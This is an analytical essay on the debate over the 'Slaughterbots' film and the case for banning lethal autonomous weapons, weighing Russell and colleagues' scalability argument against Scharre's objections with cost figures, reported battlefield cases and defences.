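# The "Slaughterbots" Reply: Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark's Case Against Autonomous Weapons

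## The film, Scharre's critique and the reply

"Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'—A Response", by Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* on 23 January 2018. The article defends "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film in which tiny flying robots find and kill people without human control, against the military analyst Paul Scharre, who had criticized the film in the same magazine a month before. Its main claim is that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction (WMDs). A weapon is scalable if an attacker can use far more of it without needing proportionally more people to operate it. "WMD" usually means a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, but the article extends the term to any weapon that lets a few people kill very many.

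The exchange ran to three articles in six weeks. Scharre's critique, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), appeared on 22 December 2017, the reply followed in January, and Scharre's rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), closed the series on 1 February. Russell, Aguirre and Tegmark came back to the subject in *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2021, this time with Emilia Javorsky, under the title "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned", which CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists among Russell's writings of that summer. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, at Berkeley.)

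Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark all had a stake in the film. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, came up with the idea for it. He had earlier spent more than a decade working on verification for the treaty banning nuclear tests. Aguirre and Tegmark are physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that paid for the film, and Conn ran its media work. Scharre led the working group behind the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons from 2009 to 2012, and by 2017 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic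 Scientists*, two weeks before Scharre's critique came out, Russell suggested that other countries might adopt a similar policy as an informal moratorium while they worked towards a treaty.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russell explained the idea most fully some years after the exchange, in his 2022 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where he compared such a weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but nobody tells it which moves to make. Within a few moves the game reaches a position that no one has ever seen, and the program decides where to move and which enemy pieces to take. Similarly, whoever launches an autonomous weapon may describe the target in advance, but the weapon chooses whom to attack based on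 what its camera picks up later, information the operator did not have at launch. The weapon need not be conscious or wish anybody harm.

The comparison shows who makes the decision but not how good the decision will be, because a chess program is always given the identity of each piece, while a weapon has to work out what it is looking at from an image. Autonomous weapons also differ in how much they decide. If the operator loads one known face, the machine only has to find a match, but if the operator loads a description, such as an age range and a uniform, the machine decides who fits it.

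A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, because a person flies it and chooses when it fires. A microdrone is any flying robot small enough to hold in the hand, with or without a pilot. In everyday speech, "drone" covers both piloted and autonomous aircraft. Russell told Crowder that the film's makers kept using the word for want of a better one, although they knew this irritated American officials, who did not want their piloted aircraft caught up in treaty talks. The makers considered ten or fifteen names, including "Slaughterbots", which Russell thought had come from the production team.

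Israel's Iron Dome missile defence selects and attacks targets by itself, so on a literal reading of the definition it is an autonomous weapon. Righetti and colleagues (2018) exclude such systems because they respond to incoming missiles and do not go looking for people. Russell's essay makes the same distinction, calling them autonomous but not lethal. Antipersonnel mines have killed people automatically for generations. Righetti and colleagues distinguish them from autonomous weapons because a mine cannot tell one victim from another, reaches only whoever steps on it, and runs no algorithm that acquires a target and decides to kill. The dispute between Scharre and the four authors concerns weapons that seek out people, a narrower class than the definition covers.

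### The film and its makers

"Slaughterbots" went online on 12 November 2017 and runs for just under eight minutes. In one of its two storylines, the chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, unveils a microdrone on stage in the style of a consumer product launch. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a small explosive charge. It flies at a mannequin and blows open the mannequin's head. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* describes a later scene in which a bomber drops $25 million worth of the devices over a city. The executive says this is "enough to kill half a city" and adds, "The bad half." He claims that the drones make nuclear weapons obsolete and shows a form on which customers can define the enemy by age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity.

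The other storyline shows what happens once such weapons are in circulation. Microdrones attack the US Congress and kill politicians from one side; Breaking Defense describes the victims as every member of a particular party. Later, two men release a swarm from the back of a van. It flies to a university, enters a building and kills students in a lecture hall. A newsreader reports that investigators looking for a motive have turned to social media and to a video the victims had shared, which exposed corruption. The film then returns to the executive, who explains that with the right data a customer can find enemies by something as minor as a hashtag.

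Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, while a large number launched together without coordination is a mass attack. The drones in the film do coordinate, since larger ones blast holes in walls so that the small ones can get through.

Nobody in the film learns who ordered the killings. Russell later described this half of the story as a series of unattributed atrocities. The missing attribution matters to the later argument because Scharre took the attackers to be terrorists, when they could also be a government, a faction or a private group with a grudge.

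Russell appears as himself at the end of the film. He says it is "more than just speculation" because it shows the results of combining and miniaturizing technologies that already exist. He acknowledges that AI could do people enormous good, "even in defense", but says that letting machines choose to kill humans would be devastating to security and freedom. He concludes that there is still time to prevent the future shown in the film, but "the window to act is closing fast".

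Russell had wanted a film because he thought words had failed. In Crowder's interview, he recalled a meeting where a very senior Defense Department official assured him in all seriousness that experts had found no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell had been warning about people using obedient machines in enormous numbers. He reasoned that if an official at that level had misunderstood, probably everyone had. In his 2022 essay, he put much of the blame on the press, which kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with Terminator-style robots. In his view, those pictures misled the public by making the weapons look like science fiction and by suggesting that the danger was a machine that becomes conscious and hates people.

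Russell wrote a one-page treatment for the film, but little of it survived. The production company, Space Digital, developed the script with him and came up with the executive's sales pitch, which became the best-remembered part. FLI funded the film once the script had taken shape. Every drone on screen is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's palm. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban, hosted the first public showing. Some early reports, including Xconomy's, wrongly named it as the producer.

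That showing took place in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a side event during a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a United Nations treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and 128 states had joined it by March 2025. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014. In 2017 they moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose first session ran from 13 to 17 November, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). FLI's own announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), put attendance at more than 70 countries. The setting suited the film, because the diplomats and officials whom Russell felt he had failed to reach were in one building, at the start of a process that could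 lead to a treaty.

Russell had already put the case to the CCW in 2015, when he spoke as an AI expert. He recalls that he tried to appeal to national self-interest, arguing that cheap, scalable weapons would leave every country less secure. The Americans and the British were not pleased. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one determined government can hold up all the others. The 2017 session ended with an agreement to go on talking, which Scharre called inconclusive and Russell called a small victory. AFP's *'Killer robots' talks in battle against the clock* (2026) reports that states were still talking in November 2026 and were short of time.

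### The articles in *IEEE Spectrum*

Scharre granted that the film worked. As propaganda, he wrote in the critique, "it works great"; as a substantive argument for a ban it "fails miserably". He thought that the polish of the production carried viewers past gaps in the logic, and he set out to name those gaps. He did not dispute that a world in which terrorists could release swarms of killer drones would be terrifying. His question was whether the steps leading to that world were believable. He found four assumptions in the film, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article on Scharre's side of the argument, quotes in full. In substance they are these:

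1. Governments will mass-produce lethal microdrones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against the microdrones exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
4. Terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

In Scharre's judgement they ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

In the listed assumptions, factories have to produce the weapons, the weapons have to get past defenses, terrorists have to obtain some of them, and those terrorists have to be able to use them at scale. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the film's ending becomes less likely, or at least less bloody. But the last two concern only terrorists. A government that built such weapons and used them against another country, or its own citizens, would need only the first two to hold. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark's central claim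 is about what a small number of people could do with autonomous weapons, whoever those people are, so much of it could hold even if Scharre is right about terrorists.

Scharre also doubted that a ban would stop terrorists from making crude autonomous weapons. He was not even sure that it would cover the weapons in the film, which kill fairly selectively.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark answered Scharre in detail and ended with three conclusions. The first was that they and many other experts still "find plausible the view that autonomous weapons can become scalable weapons of mass destruction". The words "plausible" and "can become" commit them only to a serious possibility, so Scharre could not refute the claim just by showing that the film's particular story is unlikely.

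In their second conclusion, they called Scharre's view that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive "inconsistent with the historical record". In the weeks around the film's release, Russell and Tegmark had been citing the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

Finally, they called it "at best, wishful thinking" to suppose that "an unregulated arms race in autonomous weapons" would make people safer. They did not attribute this idea to Scharre by name, as they had his claim about the ban. The difference matters because a person can doubt that a ban would work without wanting an unregulated race. Russell himself had told Crowder that there was "a whole continuum of measures" short of a total ban, from advance notice of new weapons to a prohibition on antipersonnel weapons only.

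Scharre thanked the four for a thoughtful article and used the rejoinder to show readers where the two sides disagreed, rather than to prolong the dispute. By his account they did not disagree about what engineers could build, and their earlier statements largely support him. Russell had told Crowder that a weapon like the one in the film would take a good engineering effort but no research breakthrough, and perhaps less than two years in a wartime crash programme. Scharre had written in the critique that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Their predictions differed on what governments would buy, how well armies would guard such weapons and prepare against them, and whether a treaty would change anyone's behaviour.

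Russell and Scharre still disagreed about defences. Russell knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, while Scharre thought that chicken wire would stop the film's microdrones. That disagreement is at least partly about engineering. In his rejoinder, Scharre attributed such disagreements as much to science and engineering as to politics, sociology and "how human institutions react to technology".

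## Does autonomy make a weapon scalable to mass killing?

Much of the quarrel with Scharre is about how governments, armies and terrorists will behave. The reply's central argument starts earlier, from what the word "autonomous" means. It has four steps:

1. An autonomous weapon does not need a human supervisor of its own.
2. A few people can therefore launch a very large number of them.
3. The number of deaths then depends on how many weapons the attackers have, and no longer on how many operators.
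4. Such weapons are therefore potentially weapons of mass destruction.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy".

Russell had already made this argument in *Robots in war* (2016), an article for the World Economic Forum. He wrote that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and that those soldiers need roughly a whole state to support them, whereas a million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compared the weapons to Google, which answers billions of queries a day by adding computers without adding people in proportion.

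### What follows from the definition

Only the claim about supervisors follows from the definition alone, because a weapon that chooses its own targets doesn't need anyone to watch it. Somebody still has to buy the weapons, store them, move them within reach of the target and release them. In a 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell imagined a million small drones launched at once from an ordinary shipping container, a scenario he called speculative. That would remove most of the handling, but it depends on the drones' size and price rather than their autonomy.

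The claim that deaths rise with the number of weapons also depends on the hundred-thousandth drone doing roughly as much harm as the first. That drone has to have the range to reach people, work when it gets there and survive any defenses. The comparison with Google is weakest here, because Google can answer more search queries without having to overcome anyone's defenses.

Some existing weapons meet the definition but are not practically scalable. The Israeli Harpy, which Russell described in the podcast, circles an area for up to six hours and dives on whatever matches its target description. It needs no pilot, but it is about eleven feet long, too large for a million of them to fit in a container. Antipersonnel mines need no supervisors either, but they stay where soldiers put them. The definition requires only autonomy, but a weapon that a few people could use to kill a whole city's population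 would also have to be mobile, small and cheap.

"Inescapable" is therefore too strong for the argument as a whole, although the reply's "potentially" partly qualifies the claim. Autonomy does remove one limit, the supply of operators. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons who appeared on the podcast with Russell, noted that a security guard can watch fifty video feeds of empty hallways. In a battle, where everything moves and the enemy is hiding, a person can follow far fewer. An army that wanted to use hundreds of thousands of drones would have to let them choose their own targets.

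### A worked example

The executive in the film quotes $25 million for enough drones to kill half a city. The illustrative figures below assume a price of $100 per drone, which Aguirre, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, considered plausible for mass production with near-future technology. At that price, $25 million buys 250,000 drones. The figures also assume that 80% of the drones that arrive kill someone, and that no two attack the same person.

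| Share of drones that defences stop | Drones that arrive | Deaths, at most | Cost of drones per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 200,000 | $125 |
| 90% | 25,000 | 20,000 | $1,250 |
| 99% | 2,500 | 2,000 | $12,500 |

The death toll depends much more on the defences than on the drones' reliability. If only half of the arriving drones worked, an undefended city would still lose up to 125,000 people. A defence that stopped 99% of the drones would cut deaths a hundredfold but still leave 2,000 people dead.

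In his 2022 essay, Russell argued that a weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is "perfectly adequate according to military standards". Someone worried about failures could send three weapons instead of one. If each independently fails 20% of the time, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time.

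That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Three drones of the same model run the same software and approach the same person in the same light. If fog, a closed door or a jammer stops one, it will probably stop the others. If they always fail together, three drones do no better than one. Kallenborn raised a related worry that in a swarm, where drones share information, one drone's mistake can become the mistake of ten thousand. Sending three drones also triples the cost per target.

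### What counts as mass destruction

People who use the term "weapon of mass destruction" disagree on how many deaths it requires. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn cites a review by Seth Carus that found twenty definitions within the US government alone. In the 2022 essay, Russell considers it self-evident that a weapon is one of mass destruction if one person at a keyboard could use it to kill a million people with a single command. Aguirre gives no number. For him the defining feature is that one person can use the weapon to directly kill many people with very little support. With guns, tanks and aircraft, by contrast, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing.

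Both definitions capture Russell and Aguirre's fear that mass killing would no longer require the cooperation of many people. But they apply more naturally to an arsenal than to a single weapon. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city, while a microdrone kills one person, so mass killing would take a large number of drones. Even the undefended attack in the table falls short of Russell's figure. At the same price and success rate, killing a million people would take 1.25 million drones and cost $125 million.

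Kallenborn's case for the label is narrower. He would apply it only to armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, whose drones move by themselves, choose their own targets and work together. A mass attack by drones that do not coordinate would fall outside his category, although the reply's argument applies to it just as well. One of his two reasons is that a swarm can grow large enough to pass any casualty threshold, whether one thousand or two thousand. To show how easily numbers grow, he cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. Those drones were unarmed and did not have to find anybody, so they are better evidence that many drones can be launched than that they can kill many people. Kallenborn accepts that the harm would depend heavily on circumstances, including air defences, and that if slaughterbots became common, states might "just hang nets everywhere".

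His other reason is that swarms are inherently indiscriminate. A machine would have to tell a rifle from a rake, a soldier from a civilian and a fighting soldier from a wounded one, often with the view partly blocked. He doubts machines will do this reliably in the near future, if ever.

Russell and Aguirre worry that the weapons would be selective. Russell writes that a properly programmed swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or all the members of a religious group, and leave the buildings standing. Aguirre thinks this makes the weapons more likely to be used than nuclear weapons, because an attacker would have fewer qualms about killing only a group it hates and could then occupy an undamaged city.

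The two positions can be reconciled, because sorting people by apparent age or sex is much easier than identifying lawful targets, and a swarm could do the first well but the second badly. Such a swarm would suit an attacker planning a massacre, who would not mind the errors, but would be of little use to an army trying to obey the laws of war. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, also sees a potential for mass destruction, and accuses armies and the arms industry of playing it down by presenting the weapons as precise and clean.

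Russell also argues, crediting others, that a war fought with such weapons could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. Everybody would recognise the first use of a nuclear weapon, and leaders can threaten consequences for it in advance, but nobody would know which drone attack called for a response. Kallenborn has the same difficulty in deciding what would justify military intervention. He writes that ten thousand drones sent against civilians might, and that two drones sent against a military base in an ongoing war probably would not, but he does not expect anyone to find the exact threshold. The lack of a line makes the weapons more dangerous, and it also makes the label harder to apply, since at the lower end they do nothing that an ordinary weapon cannot.

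The WMD label has practical consequences, because two treaties restrict placing WMDs on the seabed and in outer space without defining them precisely, and governments have agencies for stopping their spread. Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* acknowledges that for many people the phrase is inseparable from the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Kallenborn's longer study for the US Air Force concluded that swarms could be effective at causing mass casualties but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent.

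### The components

By Russell's account, when he spoke to the CCW in 2015, much of the arms control community, including Human Rights Watch, was saying that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell divided the question of timing into four parts.

The first was a mobile platform, and by 2015 many existed, including quadcopters only three centimetres across. Formations of quadcopters had flown through narrow windows and regrouped indoors. For perception, he pointed to self-driving cars, whose software could already follow people and vehicles in video, and to robots that could map the inside of a building. For tactical decisions, he cited self-driving cars again, and programs that play multiplayer video games. The last was lethality. Piloted drones already carried missiles and guns, and he thought a quadcopter smaller than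 a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive.

The Swiss government tested that last claim in April 2018, three months after the reply came out. Its Drones and Robotics Centre set off a 3-gram charge against a model of a human head and concluded that the injuries would be so severe that "the chances of survival are very small". Russell was right about the charge, but the centre did not test whether a drone of that size could find a particular head and reach it.

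Even when each component exists, combining them can be hard. The self-driving software of 2015 used a car's battery and computers, and a palm-sized drone has room for very little of either. Russell predicted that combining the components "would not be difficult", and the machines that have since appeared in combat partly test that prediction.

### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

The first widely reported case came from Libya and involved the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM that is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosives. On the podcast, Russell said that STM was advertising it with "autonomous hit capabilities" and human face recognition. On paper, that makes it the closest of these weapons to the film. A 2021 UN report, which Russell quotes in his essay, described retreating fighters in 2020 being "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell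 takes this to mean that the drones attacked autonomously, but whether they did remains unknown. "Remotely engaged" could equally describe a piloted drone, and a drone that can attack by itself does not always do so. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) quotes Kallenborn, who shares Russell's alarm about swarms, as saying that the episode was not a "particularly spectacular or even clear example" of autonomous use.

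The case from Ukraine is clearer, although it rests on one man's account. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test roughly two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified the report with "if confirmed".

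If the account is accurate, people chose only the area and left everything else to the drones, which would make this a real example of a weapon that seeks out and kills people. But the drones were instructed to attack whatever was there, so unlike the film's drones, they did not have to tell one person from another. Some reports call the ten drones a swarm but don't show that they coordinated. The test also provides little evidence about reliability. Two known deaths from ten drones is far below 80%, but the other drones may have hit equipment, or nothing, or people whom nobody found. The test was also done only once. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same report said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

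On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. In August, *The New York Times* reported investigators' findings, which The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found object-recognition software on board, unencrypted and still readable. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in the story, but this is much better evidence than there is for Libya or Bakhmut.

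The accounts differ slightly on how much the operators decided in advance. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, and it flew with no link to a human operator. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), they sent it towards the area and the AI reportedly picked the object. In both accounts, the machine made the final choice of target in a place that people had chosen.

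The drone failed to clear a building, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. It fits the general definition of an autonomous weapon, but its operators had sent it after an object, not the people it killed. The deaths are closer to the accidents Human Rights Watch had warned of than to the deliberate selection of victims in "Slaughterbots".

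None of the three cases involved a microdrone, and there is no evidence in any of them that a machine recognised a person's face and killed that person. But in the two Ukrainian cases, machines seem to have found targets without a pilot. The Russian ambassador had told Russell at the film's premiere that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

### The objection from cost

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accept most of the reply's premises but doubt that autonomous weapons would scale to mass killing. In a book chapter, they ask whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They conclude that swarms are unlikely to do so in the near term, partly because too few suitable drones exist and partly because states have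 other ways to kill that many people, and swarms are not clearly cheaper.

Maas and colleagues start their comparison with Aguirre's figures. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and that half would succeed, then doubled the cost to cover delivery. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues compare this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead and $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. They also cite a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological weapons, though they regard those numbers as badly out of date.

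On these figures, swarms look somewhat more expensive than most existing WMDs, though "not dramatically so", according to Maas and colleagues. They add that swarms might compete anyway, since building one requires no fissile material. Swarms are therefore a bad purchase for a government that already has nuclear weapons. But the reply is at least as much about people who have none, and for them the price of a Minuteman is irrelevant. Aguirre also notes that a nuclear weapon costs billions to develop before anyone builds the first warhead.

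Prices have fallen since, though mostly for a different kind of weapon. The blog post *Drones* (2024) estimates that the war in Ukraine has cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of ten to a hundred, so that armed groups and even individuals can afford one. It also notes that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate. Choussat (2026) argues that few barriers remain to deploying drones for mass destruction, because a weapon meant to kill civilians indiscriminately needs less autonomy than one meant for hardened targets.

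These changes weaken the cost objection less than they might seem to. Aguirre had already assumed a large fall in prices to reach $100 per drone, so cheaper drones in Ukraine mostly make his assumption easier to believe. They do not show that an autonomous microdrone costs $100, and none of these sources gives a price for one. Aguirre also leaves defences out of his estimate of $400 per death. If defenders stopped 90% of the drones, 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million. If they stopped 99%, the cost would be $4 billion, which is no longer cheap.

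The objection is also weaker against the reply than against the idea that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues agree that swarms, if developed further, could in principle cause mass casualties in cities. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark's case does not depend on aweapon that could kill a million people across several regions, and an attack that killed 20,000 people in one city would be among the worst in modern history.

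## Would the film's future come about? Production, defences and terrorists

Whether anyone could carry out an attack on that scale depends on four assumptions that Scharre found in the film: mass production, no effective defence, leaks from military stocks and the ability to coordinate a large attack. Terrorists need all four to hold, while a government needs only the first two. Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption independently has an even chance of being true. The attack would then have a 1 in 16 chance of being possible for terrorists and a 1 in 4 chance for a government. In reality the assumptions are linked, because the more microdrones governments stockpile, the more there are to steal or sell.

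Scharre also sets stricter conditions than the danger requires. In the list that Mind Matters reproduces, governments build the microdrones "to use them as weapons of mass destruction". But an army could buy them for fighting inside buildings, and its government could turn them on civilians later. The danger would also remain if the defences were partly effective. In the previous section's worked example, a defence that stopped 90% of the drones still left up to 20,000 people dead.

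### Would governments mass-produce them?

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin summarises Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark as replying that countries may have an incentive to build large drone armies. They expected most larger drones to become "carriers for multiple, shorter-range lethal micro-drones" and to release them automatically in the last moments of an attack.

Aguirre later gave Scharre's argument some support on this point. In his 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he put slaughterbots among the weapons that invite abuse but would give the major powers "relatively little real military advantage". He meant this as a reason why the major powers might agree to give them up, but it is equally a reason for them not to build any. He still thought that a determined but fairly small programme by a major military would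 probably succeed in building them within a handful of years.

Russell also thought the obstacle was production, not invention. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said that colleagues who worked on drones could build a weapon that enters a building, finds one person and kills them "as a class project". He added that the Swiss government had made some and found that they worked. That claim goes further than the test the Swiss published, which concerned only the explosive charge. Nobody had a factory producing such weapons. Russell warned that if mass production became legal and normal, swarms could become as easy to obtain as assault rifles, except that one person cannot aim and fire thousands of rifles at once.

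In late 2020 a critic commented under Aguirre's essay, in the thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, that three years had passed since the film and nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were "really not so easy or useful". Aguirre answered that the film was meant to be speculative, and that nobody would fault *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, because the war had not happened. He also pointed to Turkey's Kargu drones. The Kargu shows that a manufacturer will sell a drone with autonomous functions, but it is weak evidence that anyone is developing palm-sized weapons for killing individuals, because the current version, as Russell (2022) describes it, carries enough explosive to destroy vehicles.

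Ukraine and Russia now each build small armed drones by the million for their war, a scale that a reader in 2017 could reasonably have doubted any country would reach. Much of the work needs no arms factory. Schneier (2023), in *The Future of Drone Warfare*, quotes Tsybenko, an instructor at a Ukrainian academy for drone pilots, where staff made their own carbon frames and took batteries from Tesla cars, each of which yields about 1,100.

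Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Each one in the air needs a pilot, so they are not scalable in the sense that matters to the four authors, however many the factories make. Choussat explains that armies still need those pilots because software is not yet good enough at what a battlefield drone has to do. The drone must tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, ignore decoys, anticipate defences and find the weak side of an armoured vehicle, sometimes while other drones clear the way for it. A weapon for killing civilians indiscriminately could do without most of these abilities, so the slow progress of autonomy at the front gives little reason to think that cities are safe.

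Armies have a growing reason to automate, which Aguirre underrated. In 2020 he thought that piloted microdrones would give the United States most of the benefits of autonomous ones, except in the "rare circumstances when the signal can be blocked". In Ukraine both sides block signals all the time, so ordinary fighting creates demand for autonomy. The technology can mature even if no general wants a weapon of mass destruction.

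### Chicken wire

Scharre was most scornful about defences, calling the film's notion that people would be helpless a "farce". He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" small drones. He said something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film, and recommended layered defences against the larger drones that blast through walls. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied that small drones are difficult to defend against, and that drones working together could make their own way in.

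Scharre was right about wire, because a drone that has to come within touching distance of its victim cannot do so through a mesh. Tsybenko, who was well placed to know, said that shooting down an FPV drone was almost impossible and that "only a net can help". Ukrainians have since hung nets over roads and streets in Kherson and other places near the front. But Tsybenko also predicted that Europeans would soon have to put nets "above our cities, or at least government buildings". He agreed with Scharre about the remedy but drew a much gloomier conclusion, because a defence that is simple for one window would be an enormous undertaking for a continent. His fallback of covering only government buildings fits Turchin's general point that very good protection is possible only for a small group of people and for a short time.

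Kherson is within reach of Russian drones, and their pilots have hunted civilians there in what has become known as the "human safari". The journalist Zarina Zabrisky first reported it on 29 July 2024, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*. By the spring of 2025, United Nations monitors had counted hundreds of civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion began in 2022.

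Each side of the debate can use that number. An army with vast stocks of small drones killed hundreds of civilians with them in three years, while the film's executive promises that one attack can kill half a city. Nets, jamming and people staying off the streets explain some of the difference, as Scharre would expect. The Russians also aim mostly at soldiers, and their drones have pilots, who can chase only one victim at a time. Autonomy would remove that last limit, so the count is a poor guide to how many people an autonomous attack would kill.

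Jamming has fared worse than nets. It cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, and it worked well until both armies began to fly drones on a long optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The fibre limits how long the drone can fly, and it can be cut. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes a Ukrainian prototype that uses spinning razor wire to cut fibres as they settle on the ground, but nobody outside the project seems to know whether it works. The next step is a drone that uses onboard vision to guide itself and needs no link. With one Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, a pilot still flies the drone to within 500 metres of the target, and software takes over from there because jamming is worst near the target. The flyingpenguin post describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as an attempt to do without the pilot altogether.

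Scharre's rule that every military technology has a countermeasure holds up, but countermeasures can be countered too. Some on his list also wouldn't work against the film's drones, which have no pilot and so couldn't be stopped by cutting a pilot's radio link. Nets, guns, microwaves and interceptor drones remain options, and Scharre mentioned all of them to Breaking Defense in 2019. He also recalled a friend who mistakenly shot down an American drone in Iraq in 2005.

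### Protecting a base and protecting a city

In the same interview, Scharre gave his best argument about defences, which is that the incentive to spend money on stopping small drones grows with the threat from them. That is a good reason to expect that nobody could keep killing people with microdrones by the same method year after year. It is less reassuring about the first attack, which would come before the incentive. Breaking Defense compares such an attack with the hijackings of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people using a tactic that could perhaps work only once.

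In June 2025 Ukraine showed that a military can have countermeasures against drones and still be far from having them in place. Its security service hid more than a hundred small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bombers parked on air bases. The Russian armed forces had more experience of drones than almost any others. Schneier, in *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack*, relays a warning that militaries which trusted in electrified fences and guard posts must now reckon with cheap drones from above. The attack resembles Russell's shipping container on a small scale, and it makes covert delivery much more plausible. But a state carried it out, after about eighteen months of preparation, against large aircraft standing in the open.

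A base is easier to defend than a city because it is small, its guards expect trouble, and its commander can order everyone under cover. A city has thousands of places where people gather, and the attacker can choose any of them. This also makes defence more expensive than attack. Spending just $1 million on each of fifty large cities would cost a country $50 million, twice what the executive in the film charges for his drones, and would give each city very little protection. The country would also have to maintain defences at every site for years against an attack that may never come, while the attacker only has to pay for one attack on one place.

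The critic who commented on Aguirre's essay thought distance and walls were a cheaper way to protect cities. By his figures, a $100 microdrone could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars. A weapon would also have to carry an explosive charge and a computer, so it could not be designed for range alone.

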